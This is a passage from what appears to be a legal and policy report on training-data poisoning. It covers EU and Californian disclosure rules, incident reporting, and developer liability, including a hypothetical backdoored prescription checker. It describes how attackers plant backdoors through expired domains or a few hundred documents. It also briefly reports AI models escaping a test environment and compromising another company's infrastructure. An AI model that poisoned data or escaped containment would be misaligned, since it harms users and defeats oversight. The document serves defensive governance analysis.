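| Other sources | A narrative account, for example of commissioned human labelling | Little; the provider need not name its contractors |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Almost none; most poison is lawful text |

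No field in the template would reveal tampering. It has no place for a hash, a list of who could change the data or the results of a filter test. A provider that doesn't know its data has been poisoned would fill in the form exactly as it would for clean data. The Commission designed the summary to help copyright holders, people whose personal data was used in training, businesses that build on the model, researchers and competitors, and it limited the detail to protect trade secrets.

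The cut-offs leave out much of what an investigator would want to know. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type. A provider with 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed. That is about 700,000 times as much text as in the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Wikipedia usually makes up far less than 3% of a training corpus, so a summary could omit it even if the model was poisoned through a timed Wikipedia edit.

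The provider lists the top 10% of the domains it crawled, by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Minor blogs with planted comments would mostly be left off the list. The list also covers only the provider's own crawling, so a provider that takes its web text from Common Crawl need only name Common Crawl. The Commission recommends that providers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used content from an unlisted domain. A website owner who discovered thousands of planted comments might make such a request, but providers are free to refuse.

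### The first published summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (March 2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz assessed the first five summaries they could find. Their search in January had found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce the duty to publish these summaries until August, so the search shows how few large providers acted early but does not measure current compliance.

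The team divided the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider had named every large public dataset. Each answer scored 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted by importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension made up a usefulness score. One evaluator marked each document and a second checked the marks.

| Model and publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
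|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft had not labelled its file as an AI Act summary, and Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure that it was meant to be one, but they included it because its structure resembled the template. The file left out the section on user data, and its response to a question about public datasets was that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

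The good grades show that a small organisation can fill in the form well, but a buyer shouldn't read them as a sign that the data is secure. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires little more than a ticked box. A customer worried that a supplier's data was poisoned would therefore learn from an A-grade summary that suppliers exist, but not who they are. The evaluators had to judge correctness without access to the training data, and their one question about integrity concerns the summary document, not the data.

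### California's AB 2013

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111*, has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The requirement covers systems released since 2022 and applies again before each new release or substantial modification.

The documentation must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and how and when the developer collected the data. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material, and how the developer cleaned or processed it. The processing requirement comes closest to covering tampering, but it applies only to changes the developer made on purpose.

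Legislators weakened the bill as it progressed. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that they replaced a "description of each dataset" with a "high-level summary", and asks whether a bare list of sources would now be enough. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law leaves "high-level" undefined and provides no compliance mechanism.

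Company responses have varied. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI posted a short, general description, Google posted a brief statement covering services from Search to YouTube, and Anthropic gave the most detail. The paper concludes that none of the disclosures was specific enough to change how companies handle training data.

### Three fallacies, applied to poisoning

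Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency policies rest on three mistakes. They discuss privacy, copyright and data quality, but their criticisms apply at least as strongly to data poisoning.

The specification gap is the gap between a policy's goal and the information needed to reach it. To find out which models a known poisoning campaign has affected, for example, outsiders need to check whether a particular document was in the training data. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and report that no current policy mandates it. It would need careful design, because an exact-text search misses paraphrases, and an attacker can easily use a language model to reword every planted comment. Even full access to the data may not be enough to discover unknown poisoning.

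Companies have to disclose more than anyone checks. The paper cites American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later stopped doing random checks. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to a particular agency. The state attorney general could probably sue under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure. European enforcement is stronger, but the AI Office will not check individual works in the training data. Poisoning adds a problem that food labelling mostly avoids. A manufacturer can measure the vitamins in its product, but a developer whose data has been poisoned may publish a false disclosure in good faith.

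The impact gap is the gap between publishing information and changing anyone's behaviour. Consumers can't easily switch to a chatbot trained without web text, because almost every developer uses it. Companies may also disclose defensively. After American food labels had to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. A rule requiring developers to disclose possible poisoning could similarly lead them all to post the same warning that their data may contain malicious material. Shen and colleagues propose writing disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists and researchers. Disclosures about poisoning would probably be most useful to security researchers and large customers, who can compare a list of datasets with reports of compromised ones.

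### Whether disclosure helps attackers

xAI has sued to block AB 2013, arguing among other things that it gives competitors a "roadmap" to a company's training methods. A security version of this objection is that a list of sources tells an attacker where to plant data. Someone who knew which forums a developer had crawled could post only there, and someone who knew which small websites it used could wait for their domains to expire.

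The objection that disclosure helps attackers is weak for the best-known sources. Attackers already know that developers use Wikipedia and Common Crawl. A summary also appears after the developer has collected the data, so it cannot help anyone poison that training run. It could help attackers poison the next one, because developers tend to return to the same websites, but the largest domains are easy to guess. Disclosure also gives defenders information they could not easily guess, as the public lists of image addresses did for Carlini and colleagues.

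More precise information is riskier to disclose. A complete list of obscure websites, the dates of future crawls or the exact filtering rules would save an attacker a lot of trial and error. The names of labelling contractors would help a spy target their staff for bribery. Letting outsiders check whether a document is in the training data could also be misused, because an attacker could plant a thousand differently worded pages and check which ones got through the filters.

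A sensible rule would require developers to publish the names and versions of past datasets and give the riskier details to regulators or auditors in confidence. Developers could also let vetted researchers check whether specific records are in a dataset, with a limit on the number of queries. These precautions don't justify hiding the name of a public dataset that thousands of people have already downloaded.

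### What business customers hear

A customer needs more detail than the public does, and can promise to keep it confidential. Shen and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give the businesses that use them information about the training datasets. A signed inventory would be a good way to deliver that information.

Information supplied at the time of sale does not help if the provider discovers poisoned training data a year later. The customer then needs to know which model versions trained on the data, what the trigger is, if known, and whether to switch the system off. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models includes a commitment to report serious incidents, but to authorities rather than customers. Customers who want a warning should make sure their contract requires the provider to notify them.

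### Planted documents found in time

The AI Act does not require a developer to report planted training data if the developer removes it before any model trains on it and nobody is harmed. For example, a developer that found 250 evidently planted documents on 180 unrelated websites, all containing the same odd string of characters followed by gibberish, could remove them without reporting them to anyone.

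The definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Poisoned data that no model has been trained on has not led to any of these harms, so it does not meet the definition.

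If such harm had occurred, the recipient of the report would have depended on the product. Providers of high-risk systems notify national market surveillance authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most advanced ones) report to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

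The code of practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it to meet the "without undue delay" requirement. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the first report is due within two days if a model's involvement led to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

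Suppose the developer misses the documents and releases the model. A year later, the backdoor makes an AI agent at an electricity company run an attacker's program, which causes a serious and irreversible disruption. The developer has two days to send a first report covering the harm and the chain of events that led to it. The final report must include a root cause analysis, which would cover the planted documents. If the developer finds the documents after release but before anybody uses the trigger, the reporting duty still does not apply, even though thousands of customers may be running the backdoored model.

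It is unclear whether a break-in would make data poisoning reportable. If an intruder uses a stolen account to poison a dataset, that may well be a serious cybersecurity breach, but the five-day deadline applies only when a model's involvement led to the breach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models kept in-house. But the developer of a poisoned internal model would still have to report a serious incident only if the model caused one of the listed harms.

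Recent events suggest that the reporting threshold is unclear even when an incident has a victim. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. California officials said the incident fell below the state's legal threshold. In a later case involving RubyGems, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report. A company would therefore have little reason to think that it had to report planted documents it had already deleted.

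### Sharing near misses

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies that sign it report data on near misses only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. A company would therefore report the planted documents to the AI Office only if a related attack later succeeded.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends rules on what data developers must preserve, independent investigations of the most serious cases and a way to share lessons across the industry. Most of its examples involve AI agents attacking other systems, but the case for reporting data poisoning may be even stronger, because developers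 draw on much of the same web and one campaign can reach several of them at once. A developer that noticed a suspicious string in its data could send it to the others, along with the addresses and hashes of the documents containing it, and they could search their own data the same day. Developers that had already trained a model on those documents would know which trigger to test.

Shared reports would also help establish how common poisoning is. Even a confidential annual count of attempts would be better evidence than the few publicly known attacks.

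A duty to report incidents would need a narrow trigger, because the web contains too much spam to report every page of it. It might cover any unauthorised change to an approved dataset, and outside data that appears designed to alter a model's behaviour. Recipients would have to check reports before acting on them, since a false report could lead developers to delete good data. Full details should go only to a closed group at first because attackers could use them, which is also why developers keep their filtering rules secret.

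Companies will hesitate to report incidents involving insiders or compromised suppliers, because the facts are embarrassing and may lead to a lawsuit. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. The protection should cover the reporting but not the carelessness that allowed the data to be poisoned. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility for a neglected dataset by reporting the incident promptly.

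## Liability of developers, suppliers and poisoners

Companies want legal protection for reporting poisoned data because they may have to pay for the harm it causes. Under negligence, a person or company is liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, a defendant may have to pay even if it was careful. Courts can also punish the poisoner under criminal law, whether or not anyone receives compensation.

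### One injury, four possible defendants

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses AI software to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The chain built the checker by fine-tuning a developer's base model, which the developer had trained partly on web pages from a curator's public list. Before the developer downloaded those pages, an attacker bought several expired domains on the list and posted text there that created a backdoor in the model. The checker now approves any combination that includes one brand of painkiller. The curator had published a hash for each page, but the developer never checked them. A customer takes a combination that the software approved and suffers permanent kidney damage.

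The customer could try to sue the poisoner, the curator, the developer or the pharmacy chain. The poisoner is most to blame but is hard to find and may have no money. The companies are more likely targets because they are easy to find and more likely to have insurance. No court appears to have decided a case like this, so lawyers would have to argue from general rules.

### Duty and breach

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out the American law of negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. Each point must be more likely true than not.

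Duty is rarely disputed when someone is physically hurt, because everyone has a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others. The developer might argue that the law seldom obliges anyone to prevent a stranger's crime, but Choi notes an exception for defendants who actively increased the danger. A developer that trains on unchecked pages and sells the resulting model has arguably done that. Duty is harder to establish when the loss is only financial. If the backdoor had steered customers towards an overpriced brand, many American courts would dismiss the claim and leave the matter to contract law.

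A developer breaches its duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Choi adds that following the standards is not always enough, since a whole industry can be careless, but that a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research. The pharmacy's customer therefore has a good argument that the developer should have used hash checks, which researchers promoted for this kind of attack in 2023 and the NSA and its partners recommended in 2025. It would be much harder to argue that the developer should have used an experimental backdoor detector.

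Courts could instead judge developers by the customs of their field, as they judge doctors. Choi thinks this may suit AI better while its methods are still changing, though courts could impose liability for obviously unacceptable practices. This test could be lenient on data poisoning, because a developer could defend itself by showing that many respectable competitors also skipped the same check. Choi also warns that companies might use independent contractors to compile and clean their datasets in order to disclaim responsibility for the contractors' mistakes.

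### What reasonable care costs

One common way to judge a precaution is to compare its cost with the harm it would prevent. Leaving it out looks careless if

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where B is the yearly cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of harm without and with it, and L is the size of the harm.

In a hypothetical example, a developer faces a 1% chance each year that poisoned data will cause $500 million of harm, which is an expected harm of $5 million a year. Access limits, hash checks and filter tests would together cost $2 million a year and cut the chance to 0.4%, which lowers the expected harm to $2 million. These controls would prevent $3 million of expected harm for $2 million, so omitting them looks careless. Paying people to read every document would cost $1 billion a year and prevent at most $5 million of expected harm, so a developer could reasonably decline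 to do it.

Slightly different estimates would reverse the result for the $2 million controls. If they cut the chance only to 0.7%, they would prevent $1.5 million in expected losses, less than they cost. Nobody knows the probabilities, because so few attacks are on record, and each side would hire an expert to defend the numbers that suited it. A claimant does better to point to one cheap precaution that was missing. Comparing hashes takes little computing time even for a large dataset, so it would pass the test even if the risk were far lower.

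### Causation and the attacker's crime

The customer must also show that the injury would not have happened if the developer had been careful. This is fairly simple in the pharmacy case, because a hash check would have rejected every page the attacker had replaced.

Causation is harder to prove when the missing controls would only have reduced the chance of harm. In the invented example, the controls cut that chance from 1% to 0.4%, so they would have prevented 60% of such injuries. A customer with no better evidence could at least argue that they would probably have prevented this one. If the controls cut the chance only to 0.55%, they would still save $2.25 million a year for $2 million, so leaving them out would still be careless. But they would have prevented only 45% of injuries, and because no customer could show from that figure alone that the controls would probably have prevented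 their injury, a developer could leave them out every year and still win every case.

The developer will also blame the attacker. A third party's crime can break the legal link between carelessness and injury, but van der Merwe and colleagues report that the modern trend is to allow this only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. Years of published research and official warnings have made poisoning easy to foresee. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger, and that a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would occur.

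Some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. AI developers may ask for the same protection. The comparison does not fit well, because a gun works as designed when a criminal misuses it, whereas someone who poisons training data corrupts the model before the developer sells it. The developer is more like a bakery that sells bread made from flour someone has contaminated.

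### Negligence or strict liability

Under negligence, an injured person has to prove that a company was careless, though they may never have seen its records. This is one reason many legal scholars prefer strict liability for AI. Another is that strict liability encourages developers to do more than reasonable care requires. After the invented developer installs the controls, $2 million of expected harm remains each year, and its users bear that loss because the developer took reasonable care. If the developer were strictly liable, it would have to pay for that harm, so it would have a reason to look for precautions that no court had thought to demand, or to train on less unvetted text.

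American courts could apply strict liability to AI by classifying its development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this conceivable but note that judges are reluctant to add new activities to this category. Judges also tend not to apply the rule to dangerous objects once the maker has sold them. Product liability, which is partly strict, is another possibility, but American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

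Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a qualified defence of negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that because foundation models can do so many things, a general rule of strict liability would make developers pay for harms they could hardly have prevented. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that the original developer should have to pay when a model teaches a beginner to code so well that the beginner can break into a cryptocurrency wallet, or when a university carelessly fine-tunes a medical model and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Under strict liability, such varied risks would be hard to insure, and developers might withhold useful features whose benefits go mostly to other people. Negligence also covers models that a company only uses internally or loses to thieves, which product liability would probably miss.

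Ramakrishnan's defence is qualified because current negligence law has gaps. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone, because the loss is only financial. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. Ramakrishnan also proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to make carelessness easier to prove. A claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The doctrine would probably cover software that approved a notoriously dangerous mixture of drugs.

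These objections to strict liability are less persuasive for poisoning. In Ramakrishnan's examples, somebody misuses or alters a sound model, but a poisoned model is already unsafe when the developer releases it. The backdoor also has no benefits that liability might suppress. Choi's objection applies more directly. Strict liability pushes companies to use what they know about preventing harm, but if they don't know how to prevent it at a reasonable cost, the rule only penalizes them. Developers are nearly in that position with planted pages. Strict liability would still compensate the injured person, and developers of web-trained models would bear more of the cost of the risks those models create.

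### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has chosen strict liability for unsafe products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lists software among the products it covers. The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, make clear that software includes AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud.

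A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. Under the recitals, a security weakness can be enough to make a product defective. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with the drug checker, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. A general warning that the training data might contain malicious text would not protect the manufacturer, because a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

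Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The developer therefore cannot reduce the customer's compensation by proving that a criminal poisoned its data.

| Defendant | American negligence law | The EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | Liable if it was careless, for example if it stopped pharmacists from checking the software's decisions | Liable as the manufacturer of the checker, however careful it was |
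| Model developer | Liable if it was careless, and the skipped hash check is strong evidence | Liable as the manufacturer of a defective component |
| Curator | Has a good defence because it published hashes; a curator that published none would be more exposed | Probably not liable, because digital files as such are not products |
| Poisoner | Liable for deliberate harm, if anyone can find them | Not covered as a poisoner; national law on deliberate harm applies |

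The customer can claim the full amount from either the chain or the developer, and the two can then argue over who should bear it. If the chain had used a free, open-source model from a volunteer project outside any commercial activity, the chain alone would be liable. The curator's liability is less certain. The definition of a component includes intangible items, and the recitals give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a service that counts as a component. A court might extend this to a commercial supplier of training data, but this is more doubtful for a dataset that the developer uses only once.

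#### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as change logs and filter tests. The developer may also have to compile new documents from its records. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, so the injured person is unlikely to get a copy of the whole training set.

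The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning in this context, and the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

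#### Defences and excluded losses

A developer's most important defence applies if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, at release or while the manufacturer still controlled the product, was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. In the pharmacy case the defence should fail, because a simple hash check would have exposed the swapped pages. It would be much stronger if the claim concerned a backdoor from planted pages. The developer could then cite the final report of the TrojAI programme, which called traditional detection methods infeasible for today's largest language models.

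The outcome may therefore depend on the country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden also propose easier tests for when proof is too difficult, which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

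The directive does not cover many of the most likely harms from poisoning. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create liability by themselves. A company could not claim under the directive if a backdoored agent let an attacker into its network, and neither could a shopper who bought a worse car on a biased model's recommendation.

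An injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product is released, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. A backdoor could outlast the ten-year limit, though few models stay in use that long.

### Which countries are ready

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products placed on the market or first used after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update can make an old system count as new.

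Many states will miss the deadline. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), which brings the total to at least four. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

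Sweden will transpose the directive slightly late. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) announced on 19 November that a parliamentary committee supported a law to take effect on 1 January 2027. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) noted on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Until a late state transposes the directive, an injured person there generally cannot enforce it against a private company.

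The EU had planned a second law, for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and prove that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so someone with a purely financial loss from a poisoned model must rely on each country's ordinary rules. The debate has since reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes lawmakers as split over bringing such rules back.

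### Contracts and insurance

Contracts matter most for the business losses that the directive excludes. Penningtons' *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, advice from a British law firm, recommends that buyers of AI get warranties of data integrity, audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and an explicit division of liability. The division of liability needs particular care. If the pharmacy chain owes an injured customer $3 million and its contract caps the developer's liability at $200,000, the chain may bear most of the loss.

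A contract can divide the cost between companies, but under the directive it cannot limit what they owe the injured person. A large manufacturer can agree not to recover its losses from a small firm that supplied a defective software component. Such an agreement protects small suppliers from ruin but gives them less reason to check their data.

Insurance may not fill the gap. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and professional policies, including any exclusions, against the wider liability. A company could be uninsured for injuries caused by a poisoned model if its product policy excludes cyberattacks and its cyber policy excludes bodily injury. An insurer willing to cover the risk could insist on controls such as hash checks and charge more to developers without them. However, it would have trouble setting the price with almost no record of past claims.

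### Prosecuting the poisoner

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely concerns people who access a computer without permission. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) points out that many attacks on AI do not require unauthorized access. A person who uses a stolen password to alter a dataset plainly breaks the law. The attacker in the pharmacy case, however, bought the domains lawfully and put text on their own website, and the developer's program then copied it.

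The Act separately makes it an offence to knowingly transmit information or code and thereby damage a computer without authorisation. Damage includes anything that makes data or software less intact or less available. A prosecutor could argue that a backdoor impairs the integrity of a program. The defence would reply that the attacker transmitted nothing, because the developer fetched the page, and that nobody touched the developer's computers. Courts have yet to settle the argument. The damage offence fits an insider better, because an insider may have had permission to open the files but not to sabotage them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on whether access or an act was unauthorised, and it raises a similar question about text on a person's own website.

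Prosecutors may find other charges easier. An attacker who meant to injure patients could face charges for the injury, and one who planted false praise to sell a worthless product may have committed fraud. Musser and colleagues think existing laws probably cover malicious attacks on AI, and they advise against a new law on AI hacking because it could easily be too broad. A ban on publishing text that makes a model worse could apply to satirists, bloggers who make mistakes and many marketers. A narrower offence would require an intention to cause serious harm.

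Finding the poisoner may be harder than choosing the charge. The first injury may come months or years after a poisoned page is published. The attacker may have registered the domains under a false name and used a language model to write every page in a different style. Payment and registration records are probably the best leads, but they may be in a country that does not cooperate. Motive can also be misleading. If a poisoned model recommends one painkiller over another, the maker of the favoured brand is an obvious suspect, but a rival could have planted the text to cause a scandal.

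### Artists and activists

Some people poison their own work to discourage AI companies from taking it. Artists can use Nightshade, a University of Chicago tool that changes an image in ways people hardly notice but that mislead a model trained on it. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method for programmers, FunPoison, which adds short fragments of harmless but useless code to programs in a dataset. The programs still compile and work correctly, but a model fine-tuned on the dataset improves little, even if only 10% of the programs contain the fragments. In the paper, the "attacker" is the company that trains on the code without permission.

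Proponents of poisoning code to deter unauthorised training argue that licence terms alone do not protect code and that legal enforcement is often expensive, slow or ineffective. The method is meant to harm only those who train without permission, since an owner can still give a clean copy to anyone who has it. People are also generally free to alter their own work before they publish it, and no company is obliged to copy it.

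The main objection to poisoning is that it may harm people who did nothing wrong. A model's users suffer if it writes worse code, and they did not choose its training data. Copies of a dataset circulate without their original warnings, so a researcher entitled to use the material may pick up a poisoned one. An owner's refusal also does not always make training unlawful, since courts are still deciding how copyright applies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* discusses the risk of collateral damage from a broader protest movement that wants to make the models less useful.

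Property law offers a rough guide. Owners may fence their land, but in many places they may not set traps that maim trespassers. Artists who alter their own pictures so that models learn little from them are doing something like fencing, especially if they post a notice. An activist who publishes false medical advice in the hope that chatbots will repeat it is setting a trap, and anyone injured by it should be able to sue. Poison Fountain, which gives website owners corrupted text to feed to crawlers, is harder to classify. The text does not protect any particular work, but making a model less useful is a much smaller wrong than making it dangerous. A general ban on poisoning would treat the artists in the same way as the person who planted the backdoor in the drug checker.

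### Tracing harm to a few documents

Proof is the main obstacle to holding anyone liable for poisoned data. To win a negligence claim, the pharmacy's customer has to show that a backdoor caused the approval, that particular documents created the backdoor, and that reasonable care would have kept those documents out of the training data.

Many victims would never bring a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who never learns that AI was used to steal their bank details. The drug checker's mistake looks like an ordinary software error, and the checker passes any test that does not mention the painkiller's brand name. If somebody notices the pattern, an expert could submit 1,000 dangerous prescriptions with the brand name and the same 1,000 with the drug's generic name. If the software approved nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second, the fault would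 clearly depend on the brand name. It could still be an accident, for instance if the brand happened to appear only in harmless training examples.

The most direct way to link the fault to particular documents is to retrain the model without them. Almost no claimant could afford to do this for a frontier model, and a single new run would not be conclusive because training results vary by chance. An expert could train small models with and without the documents, but the developer would object that its own model is much larger. The pharmacy case is unusually easy because the hashes identify exactly which pages the attacker replaced. Planted pages have no earlier version for comparison, and thousands of legitimate pages may mention the same painkiller. Logs can show which account added a file, but they don't record what the model learned from it.

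Several suppliers may have contributed to one backdoor. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. If two suppliers had each delivered 250, each could say that the backdoor would have formed without its share. Courts usually make an exception and hold both responsible when either cause alone would have been enough. If each had delivered 125, the court would need to know whether 125 documents were enough, which the experiment does not show.

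Past cases provide little guidance. Musser and colleagues write that American lawsuits over ordinary security failures almost never produce a clear ruling on liability, partly because of warranty disclaimers and the limits on claims for financial loss. Most viable claims of any kind settle before judgment.

Strict liability avoids much of this difficulty. Under the directive, the customer has to prove only that the checker was unsafe and caused the injury, and the court may presume part of that. The same rule applies whether the cause was poison, poor data or a programming error. Which documents were responsible matters later, if the chain or the developer tries to recover its money from a supplier or the poisoner. Companies then have to do the tracing, and the developer at least has the data and logs that the customer lacks.

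Those logs may not exist. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A developer that searches its data and finds suspicious documents has created evidence that it knew about them. The directive only partly counters this deterrent. A court can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence it has, or if its product lacks logging that the law requires. But a developer with no legal duty to record where its training data came from may have no such records to withhold.

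## What European Union law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for providers, meaning those who develop an AI system or model and place it on the market. These duties apply before any harm occurs, whereas liability law applies after poisoned data has harmed somebody. Article 10 requires good data, and Article 15 requires protection against attackers, including those who poison data. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them, so as of December 2026 no company has to comply with either. The duties already in force for general-purpose models cover training data much less thoroughly.

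### Which systems, and from when

A stand-alone system is high-risk if people use it for certain purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. Other systems are high-risk if they are safety components of products that need outside approval, such as many medical devices. An ordinary chatbot falls into neither group, so Articles 10 and 15 do not apply to it, even if somebody has poisoned its training data.

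The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the deadline for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley says the main reason for the delay is that technical standards were late, so companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks.

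Many older systems may never have to comply. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. This rule applies to the type of system, not each copy, so a company that sells one licence for a CV-screening program in November 2027 can go on selling the same design for years without meeting Article 10 or 15. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The amended text leaves unclear whether retraining an unchanged program on a new dataset counts as a change of design, even though retraining could introduce new poisoned data.

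### Article 10 is a rule about quality

Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The provider must also manage the data properly, which includes knowing where it came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, what biases it may contain and what is missing. A recital on data quality applies the same criteria to labels.

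Article 10 requires providers to remove errors from their training data as far as possible, but not to check for deliberate tampering. Suppose a provider trains a CV-screening program on 200,000 past applications, and somebody adds 250 fake ones, all labelled "excellent" and all from candidates who supposedly attended the same tiny college. The fakes are about 0.125% of the data and hardly change its mix of ages, sexes or occupations, so the dataset is still representative. The fakes are errors, but a careful review for ordinary mistakes might satisfy the article and still leave a program that recommends anyone who names the college.

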